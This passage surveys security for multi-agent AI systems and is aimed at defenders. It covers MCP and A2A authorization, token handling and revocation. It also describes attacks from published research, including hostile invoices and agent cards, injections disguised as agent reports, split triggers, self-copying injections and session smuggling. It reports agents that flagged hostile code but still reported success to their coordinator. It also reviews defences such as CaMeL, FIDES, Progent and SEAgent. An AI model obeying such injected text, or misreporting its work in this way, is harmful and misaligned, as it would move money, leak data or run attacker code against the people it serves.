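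Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids a server from passing a client's token to another service. If the company's accounting server needs data from elsewhere, it must get a separate token. An intruder on the accounting server therefore can't use the clerk's token on the bank server.

This limits where a token works, but these are still bearer tokens, so anyone who steals one can use it at its intended server. The rules recommend, but do not require, that authorization servers issue short-lived tokens.

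The July version also tightened how clients handle several authorization servers at once. An attacker who runs one of these servers may try to get a client to send it a code or token that an honest server issued. Clients must now check the issuer's name whenever a response includes it. According to Tabata (2026) in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, credentials also stay bound to the authorization server that issued them. Authorization servers still don't have to include their name. If one leaves it out and hasn't advertised support for the check, the client continues without checking.

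MCP has no rule for narrowing authority from one agent to the next, and within a single job its permissions tend to grow. When a client lacks a permission, the server replies with the ones it needs, and the client should then request those together with all it had asked for before:

permissions(after) = permissions(before) ∪ permissions(new)

A client may keep permissions it has already been granted because it might need them later. But this means an agent that gets write access to the accounting database to correct one entry may keep that access for the rest of the job. A hijacked agent can also trigger a request for such access itself, leaving the clerk to notice that something is wrong.

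### What A2A leaves to the supplier

The company doesn't control the supplier's agent, so much depends on the supplier's developers. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires an agent to authenticate every request, and allows methods ranging from a fixed API key to mutual TLS. The agent's operator largely decides what an authenticated caller may then do.

AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) says that version 1.0 requires an authorization check on every task operation, limited to what the caller may see. If the supplier follows this rule, a rival customer can't list or cancel the company's queries. Ghumare adds that knowing a task's identifier shouldn't be enough to read the task, and that the reply shouldn't reveal whether a hidden task exists.

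Agent cards, which specify where a caller should send work and how to log in, are a weaker point. Ghumare describes two attacks that use them. In one, an attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address, so work goes to the attacker's agent. In the other, an attacker puts hostile instructions in a card's descriptions, and these reach the model of any agent that reads the card.

A digital signature can stop the address swap, but signing is optional, and the specification only recommends that clients verify a signature before trusting a card. A card may also state where to find the key that verifies it, and a forger could point to their own key. The company should therefore check the signature against a key it already associates with the supplier. Signatures do not protect against hostile descriptions, because a dishonest supplier can sign those too.

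A2A also lets an agent pause a task and ask for authorization. The supplier's agent might ask for access to the company's order system to find the missing number. The request grants no access by itself, and approving it doesn't cover later requests. A2A Protocol advises sending any credential directly to the agent that asked, over a separate secure channel, because every agent that relays an ordinary message could read a credential in it. The safest response for the coordinating agent is to refer the request to a person and never hand over its own token.

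### Servers that ask for nothing

These rules protect only the servers that follow them. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) cites a survey of 7,973 live remote MCP servers, more than 40% of which exposed tools without any authentication. The surveyors also tested 119 servers that used OAuth, and all of them had at least one authentication flaw.

Scans by security companies have found the same problem. In May 2026, Backlist's *Censys found 12,520 exposed MCP servers* (2026) reported that Censys, which scans the internet, had counted 12,520 servers at 8,758 addresses that required no credentials. In *Exposing the Unseen*, Goldberg reports an earlier scan that found 1,862 servers. The researchers checked 119 of them by hand (not the same 119 as above), and every one listed its tools for anyone who asked. The later total is almost seven times as large, but the scans used different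 methods, so the figures are a poor measure of growth.

According to Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers*, some open servers store credentials for the system behind them and use those credentials for anyone who calls. A stranger who found the company's accounting server open like this could read the accounts without learning the password, and the server would be a confused deputy.

The counts show that a company can't assume an MCP server checks its callers just because the protocol describes how to. They don't show how many of these servers attackers have used, or how many hold anything private. Some may offer public documentation and need no login.

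### What *Delegation Without Trust* tested

Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells security software for agents. They assume that an attacker fully controls the model's output, and ask whether the surrounding software still confines the agent. They set eight requirements:

- every agent's authority traces back to a person's grant
- each handover can only narrow it
- tokens are bound to their holders
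- tokens are short-lived
- keys change automatically
- staff can revoke authority promptly
- a tamper-evident log records every privileged action
- software outside the model makes the access decisions

They then compared these with the default settings of three popular toolkits for building agents, and with MCP's authorization rules:

| System | How they assessed it | Requirements met by default |
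|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Ran it with a scripted agent | None |
| CrewAI | Inspected the code | None |
| AutoGen | Inspected the code | None |
| MCP | Read the specification | One fully, five partly |

None of this involved a language model, which is reasonable because the question was what happens once an attacker already controls a model, and a script can stand in for that model. The three toolkits don't claim to be authorization systems, so the finding is that developers have to add the controls themselves. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a separate audit that reached a similar conclusion about LangGraph, which makes the LangGraph row the best supported.

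The MCP score is less reliable. One of the paper's tables gives MCP partial credit for changing keys and for revocation but none for logging, while another does the reverse. Both give full credit for short-lived tokens, although MCP only recommends them. Both also show that MCP has no rule for narrowing authority at each handover, which matches the specification.

To fill the gaps, Dantuluri and Sundi wrote a broker, about 160 lines of Python, that sits between agents and tools. At each handover it issues a new token that is narrower, short-lived and bound to the receiving agent. It checks every tool call against the token without calling a model.

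In 2,000 randomly generated cases in a simulated environment with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised sub-agent could reach all 8,100 when all the agents shared one broad token. With the broker, it could reach an average of 1.5.

Both numbers follow from how the researchers set up the cases. The broker allows exactly the actions in the sub-agent's grant, and the grants averaged 1.5 actions. The shared token allowed everything, which gives the figure of 8,100. So the simulation shows that the broker's code enforces its rule, and that an agent's reach then depends on the size of its grant, not the size of the company. It can't show how narrow a real company's grants would be. Choosing them is the difficult part, because a cautious administrator who doesn't want jobs to fail will tend to grant too much.

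The broker also withstood 11 direct attacks on its design, such as removing a restriction or using a token descended from a revoked one. It rejected all 200,000 random or altered tokens, but this test mainly checks for programming mistakes, since any sound signature scheme should make the chance of guessing a valid signature negligible. As the researchers expected, one further attack succeeded, in which the attacker presented the victim's workload identity along with its stolen token.

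Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop. That is too short to include a network trip, so a broker on a separate machine would be slower, though probably still fast compared with a language model. The researchers haven't released the broker or connected it to any of the toolkits, and they leave testing with a live model to future work.

### Taking authority back

Suppose staff discover at noon that someone has taken over the payment agent's machine. They revoke the agent's identity, and SPIRE stops renewing its certificate. Budzyn and colleagues note that revocation has no immediate effect unless the other side checks the identity's status, because the existing certificate still works until it expires. If certificates last an hour and connections last up to 30 minutes, an agent whose certificate was issued just before noon could open a connection just before 1:00 and keep using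 it until almost 1:30.

A ninety-minute delay is far too long for a bank connection. Red Hat recommends checking expiry and revocation on every call, which cuts the delay to the time a revocation takes to reach the checker. But payments then depend on one more service, and when it is down, the company must either stop paying bills or risk paying them without the check.

Revoking the clerk's token doesn't necessarily cancel the tokens that agents have already received in exchange for it. Dantuluri and Sundi judge that the token exchange standard doesn't cover revocation, so their broker treats every token descended from a revoked one as revoked too.

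Sometimes revocation is too blunt, because staff have only a suspicion and don't want to stop every job. Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, separate the authority that an agent has been granted, D, from the authority it can use at a given moment, E(t). In simplified form, their rule is

E(t) = D ∩ C(t) ∩ K(t)

where ∩ means the actions that the sets have in common. C(t) is what the system currently allows for that branch of the work, which may be in normal, restricted or "jail" mode. K(t) is what policy allows given the latest reports about the agent and those above it in the chain. Because the rule only ever removes actions from D, it guarantees that E(t) ⊆ D. No security report, true or false, can give an agent more than its original grant.

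In the paper's main example, a user delegates to agent A, which delegates to B, which delegates to C. C has permission to read and write a resource. A monitor then reports a problem with A. If the policy makes only write access depend on A's condition, C can still read but can no longer write, even though its token hasn't changed. The system also refuses the write if the latest report on A is missing or out of date. Problems further down the chain can lead to restrictions too. If C reads hostile material, the system can restrict that branch of the work and leave unrelated branches alone.

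For the purchasing assistant, this would let a warning about one invoice hold up one payment while other clerks' payments went through. But applying the policy would require knowing that the payment depends on the reading agent's summary. The delegation records alone wouldn't show this dependence, because they only show that the coordinating agent gave one task to the reading agent and another to the payment agent.

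Khan and Syed have specified this model but not tested it. Their examples show what the rules imply for chosen inputs, and they say these are not measurements. The model relies on another system to detect the problem. If that system misses the hostile invoice, the reports stay normal and the payment agent keeps its full authority. A false alarm blocks a legitimate payment. How well the model works will depend on how often each error happens, and there are no figures for either.

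### Misuse within the grant

Dantuluri and Sundi report that their broker blocked the confused deputy, which they define as an agent that is authorised to act but whose action nobody intended. The broker can't have blocked every such case, because it checks a token's signature, holder, restrictions and revocation status, and none of these shows what anyone intended. It can stop a deputy from exceeding its grant. But if the grant lets the payment agent pay any approved supplier up to 5,000 pounds, and a hostile invoice leads it to pay the wrong one, every check succeeds. Better cryptography wouldn't solve this problem, which is the most serious objection to relying on identity and delegation.

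A narrower grant partly solves this problem. If the token names the supplier, the recorded account, the amount and the invoice, the agent can make only the payment the clerk asked for. Khan and Syed cite a similar protocol for withdrawals. It requires separate checks, beyond a valid workload identity, to confirm the intent, the transaction's effects and the current state before the money moves.

Grants this narrow require somebody to know the details before the work starts. A clerk who enters the supplier, amount and invoice number has already done part of the assistant's job. That may be acceptable for payments, which are few and easy to describe, but it would work badly for a request such as "sort out the problem with this order", where nobody knows at the start which actions will be necessary. Even a narrow grant depends on an accurate supplier record and on the clerk spotting a forged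 invoice.

Attenuation also limits each chain separately, without limiting their total. If clerks make twenty requests in a day, a hijacked payment agent could receive twenty valid tokens. With a limit of 5,000 pounds on each token, it could send 100,000 pounds to the wrong suppliers without exceeding any limit. The threat model's cap of 20,000 pounds a day would stop it after four payments of that size, because the cap applies to all money leaving the account, whoever authorised it.

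## Hostile messages from authenticated agents

Tokens and spending caps restrict what an agent can do, but they don't check the messages it receives from other agents. Three properties of such a message are easy to confuse: who sent it, whether anyone altered it on the way, and whether its content is safe to act on.

Suppose a hostile invoice leads the reading agent to report a thief's account number. The reading agent signs its summary with its private key and sends it over an encrypted connection. The coordinating agent finds the signature valid, because the reading agent did write the summary and nobody has changed it since, but the account number is still the thief's. Encryption also hides the number from monitoring tools on the network between the two agents.

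Mutual TLS protects a message only between two neighbouring agents. For messages that pass through several agents, Budzyn and colleagues propose signed envelopes, which keep the original sender's signature with the content. This works if each agent forwards the message unchanged, but agents built on language models often rewrite what they pass on. For example, a coordinating agent reads a summary of a stranger's invoice, then writes and signs a new payment request. The payment agent receives a request with a valid signature but nothing to show that the account number came from the invoice.

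The signatures still help staff who investigate the theft, because they show which agent first stated the false number.

### Hostile content in a trusted agent's report

Agents that share a job send each other results and operational reports, such as errors and progress updates. A coordinating agent uses these reports to decide what to do next. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) disguised hostile material on web pages and in files as such reports. The agent that read the material passed it to the coordinating agent, which then had the attacker's code run. No agent in the system was malicious, but the attacker's request reached the coordinating agent as the output of an agent it trusted.

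The researchers tested three multi-agent toolkits (AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT) with two OpenAI and two Google models. A malicious web page got the systems to run the code 45% to 64% of the time, averaged across models. These averages don't match the paper's per-model figures, whose simple means run from 49% to 77%, but both ranges support the same conclusion. Ordinary injections, tested as a control, worked at most 1% of the time.

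The contrast is sharpest for GPT-4o, which never complied when a user asked directly for the same harmful action. In the web-page attack, systems built on it carried out the action 58% to 90% of the time, depending on the toolkit and how it coordinated the agents. A company therefore can't test the model alone and conclude that a system built on it is safe. All the models date from 2024, so current ones may do better, but a coordinating agent still has to rely on other agents' reports to do its job.

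Sometimes no single message looks hostile. In *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) split an attack between a phrase in the user's request and a hidden template inside one compromised outside agent. The attack was meant to work only if the system sent the phrase to that agent. They tested it on three small open models in three layouts: a chain, a branching network without loops, and a star, in which a central agent deals directly with each of the others. Averaged across the layouts, a basic version succeeded 23% to 33% of the time, depending on the model, and an optimised version 60% to 65%.

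Guard models that inspect one message at a time caught some of the basic attacks and far fewer of the optimised ones. This is decent evidence that such scanning can miss a divided attack. The success rates are less informative, because the optimisation also adjusted how strongly the system favoured the compromised agent when assigning work, which a real attacker might not control. An attack also counted as successful when the agent printed a marker, whether or not any harm would have followed. In some optimised tests, the hidden template set off the behaviour 40% or 50% of the time without the phrase, which would give a defender something to detect.

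### Injections that copy themselves

Some injections copy themselves into whatever an agent writes next, as the Morris II worm did with email. Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, tested this in simulated applications where a chain of agents handled an email, PDF or web page. When each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation, self-copying injections got past the second agent, which ordinary injections rarely did. Their success rate was still about 20% lower than when all the agents shared the full history.

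*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tested newer models, using assistants that could not message one another. Each simulated person had an assistant with a private memory, and the only link between assistants was the documents their users exchanged. The researchers gave one assistant a hostile document. If the assistant stored the attacker's goal and later wrote it into a new document, another person's assistant could pick up the goal. Each assistant along such a chain counts as one hop. The researchers ran 36 scenarios, with 3 to 12 assistants each, twice per model.

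| Model | Assistants that stored the goal | Runs reaching 1 hop | 2 hops | 4 hops | Estimated chance of each further hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 80% | 57% | 24% | 71% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 47% | 78% | 67% | 44% | 84% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 99% | 92% | 61% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 100% | 93% | 76% | 98% |

The last column corrects for scenarios that ended while the attack was still spreading. If S(1) is the share of runs that reach one hop and p is the chance of each further hop, the share that reach h hops is

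S(h) = S(1) × p^(h−1)

For eight hops, this gives 0.80 × 0.71^7 ≈ 7% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 1.00 × 0.98^7 ≈ 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Moderate resistance at each hop makes long chains much rarer, but it gives little protection to the assistants nearest the source. In larger scenarios with 30 assistants and three hostile documents, the attack still reached 60% to 80% of the assistants using GPT-5.6 Luna.

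The attack was expensive to develop. The researchers needed 4,002 runs to find a version that worked on GPT-5.6 Luna. They gave up on Grok 4.6 because of the cost after 571 runs, when about 20% of runs were reaching a second hop. The main attack also required infected assistants to contact the attacker's server. Strict limits on outside connections would have disabled that version and left a weaker one, in which the hostile text degrades with each copy.

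*OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI has found self-copying injections that work on its own models, in simulation only. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), OpenAI found them in June while training GPT-5.6, and they worked on GPT-5.5 and a model based on GPT-5.4-mini. OpenAI now trains future models against them. The reports confirm that the problem exists, but they give no success rates, so they don't show how common it is.

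The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cites a more reassuring 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, which found that the spread of bad ideas and behaviour between agents is currently easy to mitigate. This is compatible with the high rates in the table, because those assistants ran with default settings that neither screened what they stored nor restricted access to public websites. When the researchers applied a classifier to the stored memories, it flagged every infected one and wrongly flagged 4 of 24 harmless ones. But they had not designed the attack to evade a classifier, and one designed to do so might be harder to detect.

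### How connections affect spread

Whether an attack dies out depends on the average number of other agents each affected agent affects, which epidemiologists call the reproduction number. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) estimates that number for unsupported claims passing between agents at 0.86 in a ring and 1.21 in a network with a few highly connected hubs. In a simple model of a large network, a claim with a reproduction number of 0.86 would affect about 1 ÷ (1 − 0.86) ≈ 7 agents before dying out. At 1.21, it could keep spreading until it ran short of unaffected agents.

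Lee and Tiwari simulated a town in which agents met in random pairs. The injection reached all 10 agents in a small town after 4.7 turns on average, and all 50 in a larger one after about 10.7, so five times the population took only 2.3 times as long. The injection soon died out unless the hostile text also inflated the importance score that determined which memories the agents recalled. This is a good reason not to let a model set such scores from the text alone.

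An agent's influence also depends on its position in the network. In *ValueFlow* (2026), researchers changed one agent's values and measured the effect on the others. The effect was larger when that agent was central, and smaller when it also received messages from many unaffected agents. In a three-agent writing system, they gave a slanted instruction only to the planner. The instruction's influence weakened by at most 0.11 points on a rating scale as the text passed through the drafter and the reviser.

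The purchasing assistant resembles that writing system more than it does a large network. Only the reading agent reports what the invoice says, so the coordinating agent has no other reports to offset a false one.

In the larger document-sharing scenarios, 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, while the most infectious 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. One document was still infecting new readers 41 time steps after an assistant wrote it. Clearing the assistants' memories would not have ended that outbreak, because the document could have reinfected them. A company that can't screen everything should therefore start with the documents read by the largest number of agents.

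Rearranging the agents is not enough, though. Triedman and colleagues' attack worked whether a central agent chose which agent acted next or the agents took turns in a fixed order. Arif and colleagues found that the most vulnerable layout varied by model.

### A dishonest partner in an A2A session

An outside agent can adapt its messages to the replies it gets, which a hostile document can't do. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated this with the A2A protocol, which lets agents ask each other follow-up questions and remember the answers. In both of its demonstrations, a financial assistant asked an outside research agent for market news, and the research agent exploited the conversation before delivering the news.

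In one case, the research agent asked questions that gradually got the assistant to reveal its instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation. In the other, the assistant bought ten shares the user had not asked for. The user received the news summary as expected, and an ordinary chat window would probably have shown nothing else.

Unit 42 calls this agent session smuggling. The team found no flaw in A2A itself and had not seen the attack used in practice. The researchers showed that the attack is possible with two demonstrations in a system they built, but they gave no success rate. Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells products that it recommends for defending against such attacks.

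Unit 42 concedes that signed agent cards prevent impersonation but don't stop an attacker from taking over a trusted agent. The company faces this risk whenever its coordinating agent asks the supplier's agent for a missing order number, because the supplier's agent can reply with a question of its own.

### Fixed formats and provenance

The most dependable defence is to send less free text. The reading agent can limit its summary to an amount, an invoice number and an account number, and software checks each one before another model reads it. A hidden instruction won't fit in those fields. Operational reports need the same treatment, because Triedman and colleagues placed their attack there. The reading agent could pick from a short list of codes, such as "unreadable" or "order number missing", and ordinary software would decide what happens next.

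The values in those fields can still be false. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows this with CaMeL, which plans an agent's tool calls before the agent reads outside content. In the paper's example, the plan was to give a guest access to a house. A hostile message could not change the plan, but it did change whose ID was used. Formats also become less useful once someone adds a free-text "notes" field, and staff will want one for invoices that don't fit the form.

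Provenance, a record of where each piece of content came from, deals with part of the remaining problem, but it does little if only a model reads it. Lee and Tiwari put the sending agent's name in front of each message, which reduced the attack success rate by just 5%. Marking agents' text with a special symbol seemed to stop every attack, but 76% succeeded after the researchers revised the attack. Using both together stopped all the attacks they tried. However, they wrote those attacks by hand, and revised attacks might defeat the combination too, as they did the symbol alone.

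Provenance is more useful when code enforces it. If the account number arrives with a record that it came from an emailed invoice, the payment check can treat it as the supplier's claim and compare it with the company's records, whichever agent signed the request. Software outside the models has to attach that record and preserve it when an agent rewrites the message, because a hijacked agent could drop or misstate it.

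### Outside agents and unusual exchanges

Agents often act on each other's requests without checking whether the sender should be making them. In another of Ji and colleagues' demonstrations, a user installed a third-party search agent that had no access to the door lock. The search agent broadcast a request to the other agents, and the trusted agent that controlled the lock opened the front door.

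Their defence, SEAgent, labels each agent as trusted or unverified and tracks how information moves between agents and tools. Code then blocks prohibited paths. No attack succeeded in the researchers' tests. However, one of their rules forbids sensitive actions that follow from unverified outside content, such as paying an emailed invoice. That rule would stop the purchasing assistant from paying legitimate suppliers as well as thieves. SEAgent can ask the user instead of blocking, but the clerk would then have to judge every payment.

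The company can be stricter with the supplier's agent and give up less by doing so. A separate agent with no access to company data could ask for the order number, accept one reply in a fixed format and refer anything else to staff. It should also not pass the text of agent cards to other agents, since Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) demonstrates an attack that uses hostile instructions in a card. This arrangement loses much of A2A's flexibility, but requesting an order number requires very little of it.

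Monitoring can detect exchanges that don't suit the task. In one of Unit 42's demonstrations, the financial assistant's log had 17 entries between the request for news and the final answer. A limit on the number of messages might have ended that conversation early, but the unauthorised share purchase needed only four extra entries.

Unit 42 also recommends comparing each message with the purpose of the original request and ending the session if the conversation drifts. This check could catch a question about the user's chat history during a request for market news. Like RETA's similar check, it would probably miss a false account number in a message about a payment.

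Budzyn and colleagues warn that ordinary system monitoring can show normal health measures for an agent that is fully compromised. They recommend linking records of messages and tool calls to records of what the machine did, so that staff can trace an action back to its cause.

The monitor can detect some attacks only by looking at several agents together. AEGIS, which Li and colleagues built for research supercomputers, raises an alert when one agent writes to a location and another reads from it soon afterwards, because the two could be smuggling data. The same pattern occurs in the purchasing assistant whenever the reading agent saves a summary for the coordinating agent, so the company would first have to list the exchanges it expects and then look for others.

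### Whether a second agent would catch the attack

The company could have another agent review each payment request. If two agents each miss 10% of hostile invoices and their mistakes are independent, both will miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of them. But an invoice that gets past one model may be more likely to get past another. If the reviewer misses 60% of the hostile invoices that the first agent missed, the second review only reduces the share that gets through from 10% to 0.1 × 0.6 = 6%.

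Evidence suggests that different language models often make the same mistakes. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) found that 12 of 15 academic trading systems ran on models from the GPT-4 family, so one weakness could affect every agent in a system. It also cites evidence of correlated errors across more than 350 language models. The Cooperative AI Foundation recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally one from a different family. This should help, but in the public injection competition, attacks that had succeeded against the most resistant model often worked against the others too.

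Letting the two agents discuss the invoice may not help. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) notes that debate between agents does not consistently produce better answers than a simple vote, and that communication can spread one agent's failure to another. A reviewing agent should therefore reach its own conclusion before it sees the first agent's.

The best evidence for a second agent comes from the browser tests, where models often followed injections that they had flagged in a separate classification test.

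Detecting an attack is useful only if the detection stops the payment. In several of Triedman and colleagues' experiments, a coding agent recognised hostile code and wrote warnings into its output, but reported success to the coordinating agent, which then had the code run. In another, one agent refused to write malicious code, so a different agent wrote it and a third ran it. When the reviewer objects, ordinary code should therefore hold the payment, so that the coordinating agent cannot decide whether the objection matters.

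The reviewer also needs to see the original invoice, because a thief's account number in a summary looks like any other. If the reviewer extracts the number from the PDF independently, code can compare the two results and hold the payment when they differ. This would catch a hidden instruction that fooled only one of the agents, but not a false number printed in the usual box.

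## Controlling actions and data flow outside the model

Code performs the purchasing assistant's account check, but someone has to think of each such check in advance. CaMeL, FIDES, Progent and SEAgent extend this approach to every action an agent takes by placing ordinary software between the model and its tools.

### Rules from the 1970s

Narisetty and colleagues point out that these designs borrow from much older work on operating systems. In 1972 Anderson described the reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt to use a resource against a policy. Other programs must be unable to bypass or alter it, and it must be small enough for engineers to verify. A language model could hardly qualify, because nobody can verify what a model with billions of parameters will allow.

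In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder set out principles for protecting information. The most important here are to check every access, give each program the least privilege it needs, refuse anything that no rule permits, and keep the mechanism simple.

Biba's model, from 1977, protects data against improper changes by ranking programs and data by integrity, or trustworthiness. A program that reads low-integrity data drops to that level, and no program may write to anything above its own level. In the purchasing assistant, an agent that had read a stranger's invoice would drop to the stranger's level and could no longer use the bank account. That would stop the theft, but it would also stop the company from paying any invoice that its agents had read. Much of the newer work tries to find safe exceptions to this rule.

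In information-flow control, software labels each piece of data by trust or secrecy and works out the label of anything derived from it. One common rule based on these labels, which *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) calls "permitted flow", lets a tool send data out only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

### CaMeL and the invoice

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) builds on Willison's 2023 proposal. One model plans the work and never sees untrusted text, while a second, "quarantined" model reads that text but has no tools. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL connects the two with a program.

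Suppose for the moment that the purchasing assistant is a single agent. The clerk asks it to pay a named supplier's latest invoice if the total is 4,200 pounds.

1. The planning model receives the request and the descriptions of the available tools, and nothing else. It writes a short Python program to fetch the invoice, extract the total and account number, and look up the supplier's account in the company's records. If the total is 4,200 pounds and the account numbers match, the program pays. Otherwise it stops and reports to the clerk.
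2. An interpreter runs the program. It stores the PDF in a variable that the planning model never sees.
3. The program asks the second model for the total and the account number. A hidden instruction could make that model return false values, but the model has no tool with which to pay anyone.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and permitted readers. If the program computes a value from several others, the new value inherits all their restrictions.
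5. Before the payment, the interpreter checks the call against a policy. A sensible policy here would accept only an account number that came from the company's records.

The program exists before any untrusted text enters the system, so that text can't add a step to it. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent's tool calls stay within a plan determined only by trusted information. Untrusted data can still affect which branch of the plan runs. For example, a supplier whose invoice led the second model to report a total of 4,300 pounds would stop the payment but could not add a payee.

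A fixed plan does not protect the values that pass through it, which is how the hostile message in Ji and colleagues' house example changed whose ID received access. The labels and policy in the last two steps are meant to catch such changes, but they work only if somebody has written a suitable policy.

### One CaMeL agent instructing another

The real purchasing assistant has several agents, and protecting each of them with CaMeL is not enough. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents using GPT-5.2, planted an instruction in the applicant database, and asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The database agent and the coordinating agent both followed their original plans. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its message to a third agent, which handled notifications. That agent treated the whole message as its user's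 request, so its planning model read the planted instruction and added a step that emailed the data to an outsider.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. In the purchasing assistant, it could happen when the coordinating agent puts text from the invoice summary into its request to the payment agent. They also prove that in any system with at least two agents and a tool that returns untrusted data, some user request will let that data influence an agent's plan. The proof assumes only that agents can pass one tool's result to another, which is the main reason for having several agents.

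Their fix, multi-CaMeL, splits each message in two. The instruction goes to the receiving agent's planning model, while values go into separate variables that the planning model can't see. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and it keeps the labels on values as they pass between agents. The coordinating agent could send the payment agent an amount from the invoice, but it could not explain that the supplier had split the order and why that called for a different procedure.

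The repair was tested on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with hostile instructions planted in tool outputs. Each of five models faced 949 attacks. The average attack success rate was 12.9% with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL applied to each agent separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL.

The last two figures are too close to prove much. Most of the undefended average came from two older models, GPT-4.1 at 36.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 24.6%, while GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without a defence. The attacks were also fixed in advance. The better evidence for the repair is that every attack that got past separate CaMeL agents crossed between agents in the way the repair prevents. The researchers switched off all policies on data, so the experiment shows nothing about false account numbers.

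### Labels in FIDES

FIDES, from Microsoft, lets the agent choose its next step as it goes, so it needs no complete program at the start. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data a trust label and a list of permitted readers. When the agent combines two pieces, the result is only as trusted as the less trusted one, and only people on both lists may read it:

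readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Suppose only the company and supplier A may read A's quote, and only the company and supplier B may read B's. Only the company may then read a comparison of the two, and a policy can block any message that would send the comparison to either supplier.

The agent's context has a label too, and reading an invoice directly would lower it, as in Biba's model. FIDES avoids this by putting untrusted results into variables that the agent's model can't see. The agent can pass a variable to a tool, or ask a quarantined model about the variable's contents and restrict the form of the answer. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, which is too little to hold an instruction, so a policy may allow the agent to act on it.

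Costa and colleagues tested this on the original AgentDojo with GPT-4o. An ordinary agent without policy checks fell to 152 attacks, and FIDES without checks fell to 21. With checks on, no attack succeeded against either. The checks therefore provided the security, and the hidden variables mainly let the agent get more work done under them. The table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking:

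| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

FIDES recovers much of the performance lost to the checks, except in travel, where the policies already allowed most of the tools and GPT-4o handled variables badly. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised the travel score to 68%. But buyers would notice the fall in banking, from 98.8% to 52.5%. FIDES deliberately blocks many of the banking tasks because they tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions.

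### Rules on each call in Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) restricts an agent's tool calls without changing the agent's design. A language model reads the user's request and writes rules for which tools the agent may call and with what arguments. Code then checks every call and blocks any that no rule allows. For the clerk's request, the rules might permit reading one invoice, looking up one supplier, and paying that supplier up to 4,200 pounds.

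An agent often learns what it needs only after it starts. Progent therefore has the model propose new rules as results arrive, although a hostile document might influence those proposals. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the old and new rules. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, the new policy takes effect automatically only when

A(new) ⊆ A(old)

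Any other change needs approval. Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement. It resembles the rule for attenuated tokens, but applies to one agent over time.

On AgentDojo, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. Its initial rules, without any updates, cut the rate to 2.5%. On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved hostile tools whose names and descriptions made them look relevant to the user's task.

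### Forbidden paths between agents

SEAgent, Ji and colleagues' system for blocking prohibited paths, uses mandatory access control, which means an administrator sets rules that the agents can't change. It builds a graph of each job, with an arrow for every message and tool result, and checks the graph before each tool runs. One rule blocks any path from an unverified agent to a tool of more than low sensitivity, no matter how many trusted agents are in between. This would stop the supplier's agent from reaching the bank through the coordinating agent, if the company had labelled the supplier's agent and the bank tool correctly.

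The attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 39.14% to zero. The evidence for protection between agents is more limited, because Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for it and demonstrated it on individual cases.

The researchers measured false alarms on a different benchmark, where they were rare. SEAgent wrongly blocked two harmless tasks, both because the agent had consulted Wikipedia before recording health data or making an appointment. The researchers suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which would remove these false alarms but also give attackers a way in, because anyone can edit Wikipedia.

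SEAgent also allows any call that matches no rule, whereas Progent blocks it. Suppose the bank's server offers one tool to send a payment and another to schedule one, and the company's rules mention only the first. Progent would block the scheduled payment, but SEAgent would allow it unless a more general rule covered it. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of refusing by default would prevent this mistake.

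### What CaMeL costs

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. It used about 2.8 times as many tokens.

Other researchers have measured a larger loss. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which promotes a rival defence, confirmed that no attack in its static tests got past CaMeL, but reported a loss of usefulness of about 20% and a roughly fivefold increase in token use. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who had no rival defence to promote, found an average loss of 21.6 percentage points on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the loss was 13.4 points, and Multi-CaMeL increased it by less than one point.

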